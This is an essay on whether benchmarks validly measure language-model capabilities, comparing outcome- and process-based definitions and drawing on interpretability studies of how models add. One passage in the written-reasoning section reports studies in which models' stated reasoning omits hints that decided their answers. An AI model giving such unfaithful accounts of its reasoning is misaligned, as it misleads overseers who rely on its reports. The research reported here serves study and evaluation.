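Suppose three machines all add pairs of two-digit numbers without error. The table machine stores the answers to all 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs and looks up the one it needs. The column machine adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. The remainder machine divides each number by 5, 6 and 7 and keeps only the remainders. To add 23 and 34, it gets 3, 5 and 2 for 23, and 4, 4 and 6 for 34. It adds the two remainders for each divisor, divides by that divisor again, and is left with 2, 3 and 1. The only number below 210 with those remainders is 57. It uses more divisors for longer numbers, so its method is as general as column addition, though few people would recognize it.

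Whether all three machines can add depends on whether "can add" is an outcome-defined or a process-defined construct. A system has an outcome-defined construct if it gets the right results over a stated range of tasks, by any method. It has a process-defined construct only if it reaches its answers by a specified kind of process.

| What "can add" means | Kind of definition | Table machine | Column machine | Remainder machine |
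|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every two-digit sum right | Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets sums of any length right | Outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works out sums by a general procedure | Process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses column addition | Process | No | Yes | No |

A capability defined only by results can still rule out some processes if it covers a wide enough range of tasks. A lookup table for adding any two twenty-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> entries, far more than anyone could store. But no range of sums can distinguish the column machine from the remainder machine, because both always give the right answer.

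Machine learning researchers often define capabilities by outcomes. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses the term "causal capability" for a success rate. The researchers give a model right or wrong answers to the preliminary steps of a task and record how often it then completes the task, so the supplied answers are the cause and the capability is the effect.

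*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of solving a problem if its chance of success is above a threshold, and takes this to ensure that the model has the "intrinsic features" the problem requires. A high success rate is good evidence against luck, but it isn't enough to identify the features that produced it, since the table machine also has a perfect success rate.

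Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use two-digit addition to argue that a right answer isn't always evidence of a capability. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model is right by coincidence. On their account, a model can add if, under some conditions, it reliably gives the right sum whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is trying to add. They use "trying" loosely, without assuming that the model has a mind. They check this explanation by changing the question. If the model is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" shouldn't.

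All three machines pass this check. Harding and Sharadin seem willing to accept that result even for the table machine. They imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. His success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries if he has merely memorized the vases in the test, but they think it fair to say that he can if he has memorized every Ming vase there is. They also admit that a test of behaviour can't distinguish two capabilities that give the same results in every case. For such capabilities, they allow a tester to count a model's internal states among the conditions for success, so their account can cover process-defined capabilities too.

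### The power to cause sleep

In a play by Molière, a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The joke is that he has only redescribed what opium does. A capability defined only by results seems to explain right answers in the same empty way.

Defining a capability only by results is hard to combine with the causal theory, because Borsboom and colleagues require differences in the attribute to produce differences in the scores. If the ability to add two-digit numbers consists only of getting those sums right, the right answers on a test are part of the ability and can't also be its effects. Freiesleben similarly says that one behaviour generally doesn't cause another.

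Restating the causal condition in terms of interventions doesn't remove the problem. Let *A* be the share of the 8,100 sums that a machine gets right, and let *X* be its score on a test of all 8,100. Setting *A* to a new value necessarily changes *X*, so the formula holds, but only because *A* and *X* are the same quantity. To read the formula causally, we have to assume that the attribute and the score are distinct.

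One way to make a capability distinct from its results is to define it by what a system would do. A calculator lying unused in a drawer can still add. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also needs a definition like this, because it describes some capabilities as latent in a model until a suitable prompt brings them out, and behaviour that hasn't happened can't be in the model. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A glass has the disposition to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

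Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions cause anything. David Armstrong held that a vase's fragility can help cause it to break. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that it can't. They reasoned that the molecular structure of the glass and the blow are together enough to break the vase. Fragility is a different property from that structure, since things with other structures are fragile too, so it contributes nothing to the breaking.

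### The mechanism behind the answers

A defender of outcome definitions could accept this argument and use the word "capability" for whatever property produces the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), David Lewis included such a property in his analysis of dispositions to handle cases like that of a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it doesn't yet have the disposition to do so. On Lewis's analysis, an object has a disposition only if it has an intrinsic property that, if the object kept it, would combine with the triggering event to cause the result. For a fragile glass, this property is its molecular structure.

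Scientists already look for the properties that underlie abilities. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* discusses how neuroscientists found the physical basis of some simple kinds of learning, including classical conditioning. If "the ability to add" refers to a basis of this kind, the ability can cause right answers, and explaining them by it is not empty.

But the three machines have different bases, so the phrase would refer to a different property in each. This makes scores hard to compare. Suppose the column machine stops carrying from the units to the tens. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so it now gets 55% of two-digit sums right. Suppose the table machine also drops to 55% because it loses 3,645 of its entries at random. The scores are equal, but they don't reflect equal amounts of any one thing. A single repair would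 restore the column machine to full marks, while the table machine would need all 3,645 entries restored.

Lewis also considered a styrofoam dish within earshot of someone who hates styrofoam. When anything strikes the dish, he hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, yet it doesn't seem fragile. Lewis replied that fragile things break through a "direct and standard process", and that the dish does not. If Lewis is right, even fragility is defined partly by how a thing breaks.

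Clever Hans was much like the dish, since his questioner's movements led him to tap out the right total. The philosopher Sungho Choi prefers to say that the dish really is disposed to break when struck in the styrofoam hater's presence. On this view, Hans and his questioner together could answer sums, just as a language model can add with the help of a calculator program. This keeps the outcome definition but changes which system has the capability.

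### Explaining a sample, or estimating from it

Perhaps a capability can explain a score without being a separate cause of it. If a teacher asks why a pupil got twenty particular sums right, it is informative to hear that the pupil gets nearly all such sums right. That makes luck unlikely and means that the twenty weren't unusually easy for her. Even explaining someone's sleep by opium's "dormitive virtue", its power to cause sleep, tells us that the opium was responsible rather than the late hour.

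This is an explanation, but not a causal one, because the twenty sums are among those that the pupil gets right, and a whole doesn't cause its parts. If we erased the table machine's entry for 71 + 18, which isn't on the test, its success over the whole range would fall slightly, but its answers on the test would stay the same.

In the column machine, damage to the step that adds 1 and 8 in the units column would spoil 81 sums in all, probably including some on a long enough test. The machine's success on other sums is evidence about the test because the same steps produce both. Those steps are a common cause of the answers, as in a reflective model. The table machine's total, by contrast, is closer to an index, since each right answer has its own stored entry.

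A tester can also give up the causal claim and treat the score as an estimate. If she draws *n* sums at random from the 8,100, the share the machine gets right estimates *p*, its share of right answers over the whole range, with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 sums and either of the damaged machines, this is about 5 percentage points. Similarly, a pollster can estimate what share of voters support a candidate without supposing that an attribute called "support" causes people's answers.

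This seems the best defence of outcome-defined capabilities, and such an estimate is enough for many purposes. But it needs a random sample from a defined range of tasks, and nobody has a list of all mathematical reasoning problems to sample from. Contamination would also spoil the estimate, even with a random sample. Harding and Sharadin add that the test should resemble the work the model will do. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain a higher proportion of them.

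The estimate also avoids the causal theory's requirement without meeting it. It comes close to classical test theory, which Borsboom and colleagues found makes every test valid by definition for its own true score. The estimate supports no conclusion about tasks outside the range either. On three-digit sums, the column machine that doesn't carry from the units would still get 55% right, while the table machine would get none.

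### An attribute that can do the causing

The causal theory also applies to systems that don't work as people do. Its two conditions aren't specific to people, and Borsboom and colleagues accept that equally intelligent people may solve the same item through different processes. The theory requires that the attribute named in the claim cause the differences in scores. The remainder machine meets this requirement for the claim that it "works out sums by a general procedure", even though no child adds that way.

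That attribute is also distinct from the score. A machine that has the procedure can still give a wrong answer because it misreads a digit, and one that lacks the procedure can give the right answer because it has stored the sum. We can also describe what the procedure does between the question and the answer, which we couldn't do for an ability defined only as getting sums right.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could object that "having a general procedure", like fragility, causes nothing, because each machine's particular steps produce its answers. The same argument would apply to temperature, which depends on different motions in a gas and in a solid, yet few people would conclude that temperature doesn't cause thermometer readings. Physicists group these motions together because they have many effects in common. The two general procedures also share some effects, since both carry over to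 longer numbers and a single fault in either one makes many related answers wrong. It is much less clear whether the processes called "reasoning" have as much in common.

The table machine can also satisfy the causal theory if the tester names a suitable attribute, such as the number of sums it has stored. If someone restored some of the missing entries, the machine's expected score on a random test would rise. The test is therefore valid for that attribute, just as a test of capital cities can be valid for factual knowledge. If the tester reports the same score as a measure of skill in calculation, she is wrong about this machine, even though every number in her report is correct.

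### Mechanistic substitution

Many psychological constructs seem to be defined by a process. In his review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where a model's output comes from a different process than the one assumed when interpreting the score. His example is a model that agrees with "I feel anxious in social situations" because of which words tend to occur together in text. Lin writes that anxiety in people presupposes experience over time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established these in current language models.

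The best evidence of substitution in Lin's review comes from a test of whether the test-taker recognizes that a character has said something hurtful unknowingly. In a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, LLaMA2-70B did better on this test than both people and GPT-4, although it did poorly on most related tests. The researchers then added stories implying that the speaker did know, which worked as conflict items, and the model's answers didn't change accordingly. It was biased towards attributing ignorance to characters, which happened to be right on the original items.

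Lin thinks researchers should develop "computational analogs", which keep a construct's theoretical role but allow for a different mechanism. This is a sensible way to avoid requiring human processes, but some of his examples don't meet the causal condition. His analog of anxiety might consist of signs of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation. These are features of a model's output, so if the analog is just this pattern, it can't cause the pattern. The same is true of an analog of conscientiousness that consists of orderly answers and consistent formatting. His analog of introspection is a capacity to monitor, control and accurately report the model's own internal activity, which can satisfy the theory because what the model detects about its own activity could cause what it reports.

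Lin leaves open what evidence would show that an analog "preserves explanatory structure rather than merely relabeling surface text regularities." On the causal theory, researchers would need evidence of an internal state that affects the output and plays the role in the model that anxiety plays in a person. They could call that state an analog of anxiety without claiming that the model feels anything.

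### Is next-token prediction a rival process?

Lin replaces the psychological process with next-token prediction. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. A language model takes in a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary on how suitable it is as the next one. A separate procedure uses those scores to pick a token, which is added to the list. The model then repeats this with the longer list.

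Saying that a language model "only predicts the next token" describes its input and output but leaves open how it arrives at its scores. We could build any of the three adding machines into such a model. Given "23 + 34 =", each would give "57" the highest score, one by looking it up, another by carrying and another by using remainders. The phrase would be true of all three, just as it is true that a child doing arithmetic only writes one digit after another. It fails as a general argument that models don't add, or don't reason, because it describes what they do at a different level and doesn't offer a rival explanation of how they do it.

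Harding and Sharadin make a related point about the claim that language models merely repeat statistical patterns. The best way to summarize the patterns in a huge body of text may be to represent the structure behind them. Developers also train many chatbots further by rewarding responses people prefer, so prediction is only part of what these chatbots are trained to do.

Still, training on prediction gives a reason to suspect particular processes. A model might give whichever number most often followed the same symbols in its training text. This is an alternative to addition because the two can lead to different answers. Suppose the text often repeats a joke in which 23 + 34 makes 75. A model that follows frequency would answer 75, while all three machines would answer 57. Learning the joke would also help a model predict that text, so a tester has good reason to include such items.

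The same reasoning applies to anxiety. An anxious person also produces her sentences one word at a time, and her anxiety affects which words she chooses. So predicting tokens doesn't rule out an internal state that affects a model's predictions as anxiety affects her words. Lin is right that a model's agreement with a questionnaire item doesn't show that it has such a state. But his reason should be that nobody has found the state and traced its effect on the answer, not that the model predicts tokens.

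## Can looking inside a model show what caused its score?

A researcher can inspect a language model far more closely than she can inspect a child. She can record the numbers the model computes while answering a question, change some of them, and run the same question again. In principle, this could reveal the response process that the causal theory requires.

Suppose a tester claims that a test of 100 sums measures whether models work out sums by a general procedure. To support this claim by looking inside a model, she has to find something that corresponds to the procedure, not just something that accompanies right answers. She has to show that it affects the model's answers across the whole test, including the wrong ones. She also has to show that models differ in it and that these differences account for the differences in their scores.

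### Reading, disabling and copying

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Training fixes the model's parameters, but the activations change with every question. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and units called neurons transform the information at a single position.

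Probing means reading a variable from the activations. To probe for a sum, a researcher runs the model on many additions, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple formula that predicts the sum from them. If the formula works on additions that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about the sum. But this shows only a correlation, and the model may never use the information.

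In ablation, a researcher disables a component of the model by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many questions, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because this is an intervention, a fall shows that the component had an effect. It doesn't show what the component does, because the model may need it to answer questions of any kind, just as students need light to sit an exam.

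Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another. The researcher runs 23 + 41 and saves the activations of one component. Then she runs 23 + 34 with the saved activations in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from 57 to 64, the component carries information about the second number or the total, and the model uses it. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) measures the effect of a patch as

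$$P(y \mid \text{patched run}) - P(y \mid \text{unpatched run})$$

where *y* is the target answer, here 64. Patching is also causal evidence, and usually more specific than ablation, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer and not just a worse one.

### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities describe much of how the models represent a number *a*. One is *a* itself. The other eight are

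$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand on a dial with *T* marks. On the ten-mark dial, the hand points to 3 for 23 and to 4 for 34. Adding the two turns gives 7, the last digit of the sum, 57. On the hundred-mark dial, adding the turns gives 57 itself. This method is much like the remainder machine's.

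To test whether GPT-J uses these quantities, they ran it on sums with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the ones their formula gives for the right number. They then measured how much this raised the model's internal score for the right answer. At the best layer, copying in the real activations for the right number raised the score by 8.34, using the formula's raised it by 7.21, and using those from a polynomial with equally many terms raised it by 3.09.

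They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. When they set all but 1% of the neurons to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums. They suspect the model combines the two numbers using an identity such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate how the neurons do this, so the central step of the proposed method is still a hypothesis.

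In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had described two of the same models differently. They argued that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and make matching answers slightly more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the questions that fit it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other questions.

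I think the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the total is odd looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could also be part of a two-mark dial. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons of this kind in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, which form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Disabling these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

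The same neurons help the model answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It seems to treat August as 8, add 6, and only later convert 14 into February.

Probing alone could have suggested the wrong process here. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents the months as points on a circle at the word "August", which might suggest that it finds the answer by moving around that circle. But the model had already combined the month and the number at layer 18, and at the position where it computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

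These results make it unlikely that the models store 10,000 separate sums, as the table machine would. Twenty-eight neurons that respond periodically look much more like a procedure, though it is less clear how general that procedure is. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers that each fit in a single token, and they point out that models which split numbers into digits need another method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits, or groups of components, for the units, tens and hundreds digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified account of how models do arithmetic.

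Many of the interventions also used only questions that the model answers correctly, but a score depends on the wrong answers too. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers and found that the relevant neurons had supported the correct answer slightly more when the model got it right. Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of their interventions, the model had computed the right sum, here 30, but failed to convert it into the right month. A test that used such questions to measure addition would underestimate the model's ability to add.

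### Broader abilities

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which of ten broad abilities, including deductive reasoning and factual recall, contribute to scores on ten benchmarks. For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used these to rank the parameters in a model's neuron layers by importance, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They then calculated the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost on each benchmark:

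$$\frac{P_{\text{intact}}-P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{intact}}-P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Some of the results don't fit the benchmarks' labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on the parameters for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction. On GSM8K, zeroing the parameters for quantitative reasoning reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, a loss of about 4% by the formula. Zeroing those for recalling details of a passage caused a loss of about 5%.

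By the same formula, disabling Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons reduced Llama's performance on addition by about 75%. The tasks are very different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Kim and colleagues had isolated much less. The 4% loss may mean that GSM8K needs little quantitative reasoning, that many other parameters also support that reasoning, or that the researchers zeroed the wrong parameters.

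It is also unclear what the zeroed parameters correspond to. Kim and colleagues chose them by their importance for a set of questions, so the label "deductive reasoning" is accurate only if those questions measure deductive reasoning. Human experts picked the intended ability for 92.2% of the questions they saw. Kelley recommended this kind of evidence, the opinion of competent judges, but it doesn't show how Llama answers the questions. The method therefore replaces one unvalidated test with another, as the psychiatrist's ratings did for the count of dots.

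Kim and colleagues report that three models had similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no value below 0.53. An average of 0.64 is weak evidence that the models answer in the same way. If one model relied equally on abilities A and B, and another relied equally on B and C, their similarity would be 0.5, although they have only one ability in common.

Freiesleben makes a similar judgement about research on model internals in general. This research has identified mechanisms for narrow things such as recalling where Paris is, representing the Golden Gate Bridge and adding numbers. He thinks that supporting realism about an ability like reasoning would require reliably linking internal structures to the complex behaviour we call reasoning. Knowing how a model adds doesn't explain how it works out what to add in a word problem.

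### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help cause the answer, because the model's later tokens depend on what it has already written. In this respect, the text is more like a child's rough working on paper than the remarks of a person thinking aloud. But the model may also reach its answer by a different process from the one it wrote down.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested whether a model uses the reasoning steps it writes, using chains of two to six facts about invented names. Suppose Blen's tutor is Grusk, Grusk's tutor is Farlo, and Voss's tutor is Zelk. Asked for the tutor of Blen's tutor, the model writes "Grusk" and then answers "Farlo". In a second run, Blen's tutor is Voss, so the model writes "Voss" instead. The researchers copy the activations at "Voss" into the first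 run, replacing those at "Grusk". If the answer changes to "Zelk", the model was using the step it had written.

In the model Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of such patches produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. The usual test, which edits the written word and lets the model continue, produced it 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. They may be right, but some of the gap between the two tests may come from the weakness of the patch, which changes only one layer directly and leaves the original word's activations in the layers before it. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the question, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time.

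The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps. Patching produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of its cases overall. That rate fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers counted only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 questions for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. Both models are small, and the task is artificial, with a single name for every step.

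*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites other recent measurements. Across 12 models with published parameters, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. In another study, models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1% to 20% of cases.

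These percentages don't all measure the same thing. A model might use every step it writes and still leave out the hint that decided its answer. Such an omission matters more for validity than unused steps do, because a tester who reads a sensible chain of steps would conclude that the model had solved the problem by the intended method.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats a model's written reasoning as a provisional clue that researchers should check against other evidence. In the first of the workflow's six stages, researchers decide what kind of claim their study will support. A researcher who wants to describe a model's psychological tendencies has to investigate its response process, for example by changing details of the prompt. If the model's parameters are public, she can also use ablation. Lin requires evidence about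 internal mechanisms only when researchers claim that a model works like a human mind.

Behavioural experiments can establish causes too, so relying on them is consistent with Borsboom's definition of validity, which Lin also cites. Pfungst showed what controlled Clever Hans's tapping without examining the horse's brain. Lin notes that on the test about unknowingly hurtful remarks, GPT-4 did badly when asked whether the speaker knew, but well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. Its low score seems to have come from a tendency not to commit to an answer. Researchers need to look inside a model when two processes, such as column addition and the remainder method, give the same answer to every item.

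### From one model to differences between models

Even a complete account of how one model adds wouldn't show that the same attribute explains another model's lower score. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. They argue that all three use the dial method, so having the method can't explain the gaps. The representation of the total even had less effect in Llama than in the other two. Llama may carry out the method more accurately or combine it with another.

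Feucht and colleagues' ablation compares an intact model with a damaged copy. It shows that a difference in those 28 neurons can change a score, but not that Llama and Pythia differ in anything comparable.

Nikankin and colleagues compared saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, between 23,000 and 143,000 steps. The heuristic neurons of the final model appeared gradually, and those already present at each stage explained on average 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at that stage. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The mechanism therefore mattered throughout, but we can't tell from this how much of the improvement in accuracy came from its growth.

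A further study could measure how accurately each copy represents the total internally and check whether scores rise with that accuracy. Since training improves many things at once, the researchers would also need to intervene, which they could do by patching the later copy's representation of the total into the earlier copy, provided the earlier copy can still use it. If the earlier copy's score rose nearly to the later copy's, most of the improvement probably came from computing the total better.

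Researchers could intervene in a similar way on different models. Suppose two models score 98% and 77%, and the researchers give each the correct total at the stage where it normally represents its own. If the scores become 99% and 95%, the gap shrinks from 21 points to 4, so about 81% of it came from errors made before that stage. Differences in computing the total would then account for most of the difference in scores, as the causal theory requires. If the scores instead become 99% and 78%, the weaker model's errors come mostly from turning the total into an answer, and the theory's requirement isn't met, even if both models use the same method.

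Feucht and colleagues have shifted Llama's answers towards totals they chose, but they had to make the inserted signal ten times its normal strength. This suggests they had not captured everything the later layers use. To test reasoning the same way, researchers would first have to find a corresponding state in each model. They would also need access to the models' internal activations, which companies that sell models usually don't give to outsiders.

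## Would another theory of validity serve language model benchmarks better?

Researchers who can't see inside a model may prefer a theory of validity that doesn't depend on what is inside it, and Freiesleben recommends one. He argues that the causal theory commits researchers to the hard-to-defend view that a capability such as reasoning really exists in a language model. Reasoning in people at least plausibly corresponds to some biological or cognitive mechanism, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have this capability, beyond producing behaviour that resembles human reasoning.

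The causal theory states what would have to be true for a test to measure a capability, so people can accept the theory without believing that capabilities exist. If nothing in any model can properly be called reasoning, the theory implies that no benchmark measures reasoning in models, and that may be correct. Similarly, a chemist who doubted that phlogiston existed had no reason to look for a definition of validity that would make phlogiston measurements valid.

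### Three defences of the causal theory

Freiesleben considers three replies that a causal theorist could make, one of which is that capabilities are mechanisms inside the model. He answers that the evidence for such mechanisms is too fragmentary to support realism about reasoning. This is a fair description of the research, but on the causal theory a benchmark may be valid before anyone has found the mechanism. Researchers can also establish causes from behaviour, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. Freiesleben is right, though, that whoever says a benchmark measures reasoning has to supply the evidence.

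The causal theorist could instead accept that models have no such attributes, stop claiming to measure them, and keep words like "reasoning" for people. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because these words help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. But someone who stops claiming to measure reasoning can still report which problems a model solves and predict how it will do on others. Freiesleben also warns that calling a model a good reasoner is risky, because people will then expect of it whatever they expect of a person who reasons well. This risk seems a good reason to restrict such words somewhat, at least until someone has checked whether the model meets those expectations.

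The last reply is that a capability is a pattern of behaviour. Freiesleben objects that a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another. Without causes, a causal diagram of capabilities becomes a Bayesian network, which only records how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. The causal theory would then hardly differ from the account he prefers. This objection succeeds for the same reason that a capability defined only by right answers can't explain those answers.

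Freiesleben leaves out a position between the first reply and the last. A researcher could propose that some models work out sums by a general procedure, without knowing which parts of a model carry it out. She could test the proposal with conflict items, or by training a model in a way that should improve the procedure and then checking which scores rise.

### Defining reasoning by its relations

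Freiesleben proposes returning to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Researchers can then define "reasoning" by its connections with other terms and leave open whether it refers to anything inside the model.

He suggests starting the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. The lowest level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The top level contains a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the broad capabilities.

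A researcher who follows his proposal writes down the network before she builds any benchmark. She then makes a benchmark for each narrow task and checks it against other benchmarks for the same task. If a company will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, she also checks that they predict how well models fill in tax forms. For each model *j*, she combines the task scores into a reasoning score

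$$R_j = \sum_k w_k\,T_{jk}$$

where *T<sub>jk</sub>* is the model's score on task *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that task. She calculates this score for every model on a leaderboard and compares the correlations with those the network predicts. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

If the correlations differ from the network's predictions, either the benchmarks or the network may be flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers are only beginning to develop careful methods for designing them. But he accepts that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Revising the network would then change what "reasoning" means, and researchers with different networks would mean different things by the word.

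To a causal theorist, *R* is an index, like socioeconomic status, and not a cause of the task scores. Freiesleben can accept this, since he doesn't claim that *R* causes anything. His aim of keeping the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the everyday one is harder to meet. We wouldn't say that a pupil reasoned her way to an answer she had memorized, however well her marks on different tests correlated. The everyday meaning is partly about how someone reaches an answer, and a network captures that part only if it includes predictions that depend on how the answer was reached.

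### Many tests, few independent models

Borsboom objected that psychology's networks are so loose that several attributes fit the same description. Freiesleben replies that this is a fault of the networks psychologists have built, not of the approach. Psychologists find it hard to give the same people tests of many different constructs, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same language model.

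Language models are easy to test, so researchers can collect many correlations. Twenty tasks give 190 pairs to compare, and a hundred give 4,950. But extra pairs help only if rival attributes predict different results for them. If nearly all the correlations were positive, they would fit reasoning, but they would also fit model size or the amount of exam material in the training data. The dominant latent variable that Kearns examined raised the same doubt about model size. Many models are also adaptations of others, so they aren't independent, and running more tasks doesn't change that.

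Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, collects evidence on whether language models show the human pattern of correlations. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that the scores all tended to rise together, as human scores do. But they couldn't interpret the four narrower factors they expected to find below the general factor. Krakauer found that a single component accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. He calls this analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks can't establish a second factor. Still, if the correlations can change this much in a few years, a network that fits today's models may not fit the next ones.

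Jung and colleagues give a more direct warning. They gave language models questionnaires designed for people and found several of the correlations that psychological theory predicts, such as 0.47 between sexism and racism. They then ranked the models by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The questionnaire scores didn't reproduce this ranking, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Freiesleben could fairly answer that a proper network should include links to behaviour, in which case the questionnaires would have failed. But then agreement among questionnaires is weak evidence of validity until someone has tested those links.

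Freiesleben also replies to Borsboom's remark that correlations are never enough, whatever their size. He argues that any real causes behind the scores will produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition. Even without such causes, he says, a match gives partial support for describing models in psychological terms. The first claim needs a qualification, because a real attribute produces no correlations among models that all have it to the same degree. The second shows how much the two accounts differ, since Freiesleben would allow some use of the word "reasoning" where Borsboom would say that the benchmark measures no such thing.

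A network could meet Borsboom's objection better if it included the results of experiments. It might predict, for example, that a model's score will stay the same when someone changes the names in a problem, and fall when someone adds a step. The ease of testing models would then be an advantage, because researchers can run thousands of such variations. But these predictions describe the effects of interventions, so a network with enough of them would amount to a causal theory of the scores.

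### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben recommends networks for deciding what a capability is. For deciding what a particular score supports, he and a colleague have adapted Kane's approach, in which a tester sets out and checks each step from a score to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the general form as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* is the set of scores for the models *F*, *A* is a list of assumptions, and *I* is the intended conclusion. The researcher states the conclusion, lists assumptions that would make it follow, looks for evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

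Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives good grounds for judging whether one model classifies images better than another, but much weaker grounds for predicting how often a model will be right on other images.

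A researcher can use this approach without knowing how the models reach their answers. One of its assumptions is that the test data are independent of the model, which contamination violates. Another is that scores hold up on related benchmarks, where a shortcut will often fail unless those benchmarks contain the same cue.

To support claims about the capabilities of language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory that defines the capability and how it relates to others, and for test items that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. The theory may be a network, a causal model or an account of the response process like Embretson's, though they don't require one of these in every case. They regard the causal and argument-based accounts as compatible because the first describes what validity is and the second describes how to justify conclusions. This is close to Borsboom's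 distinction between validity and validation.

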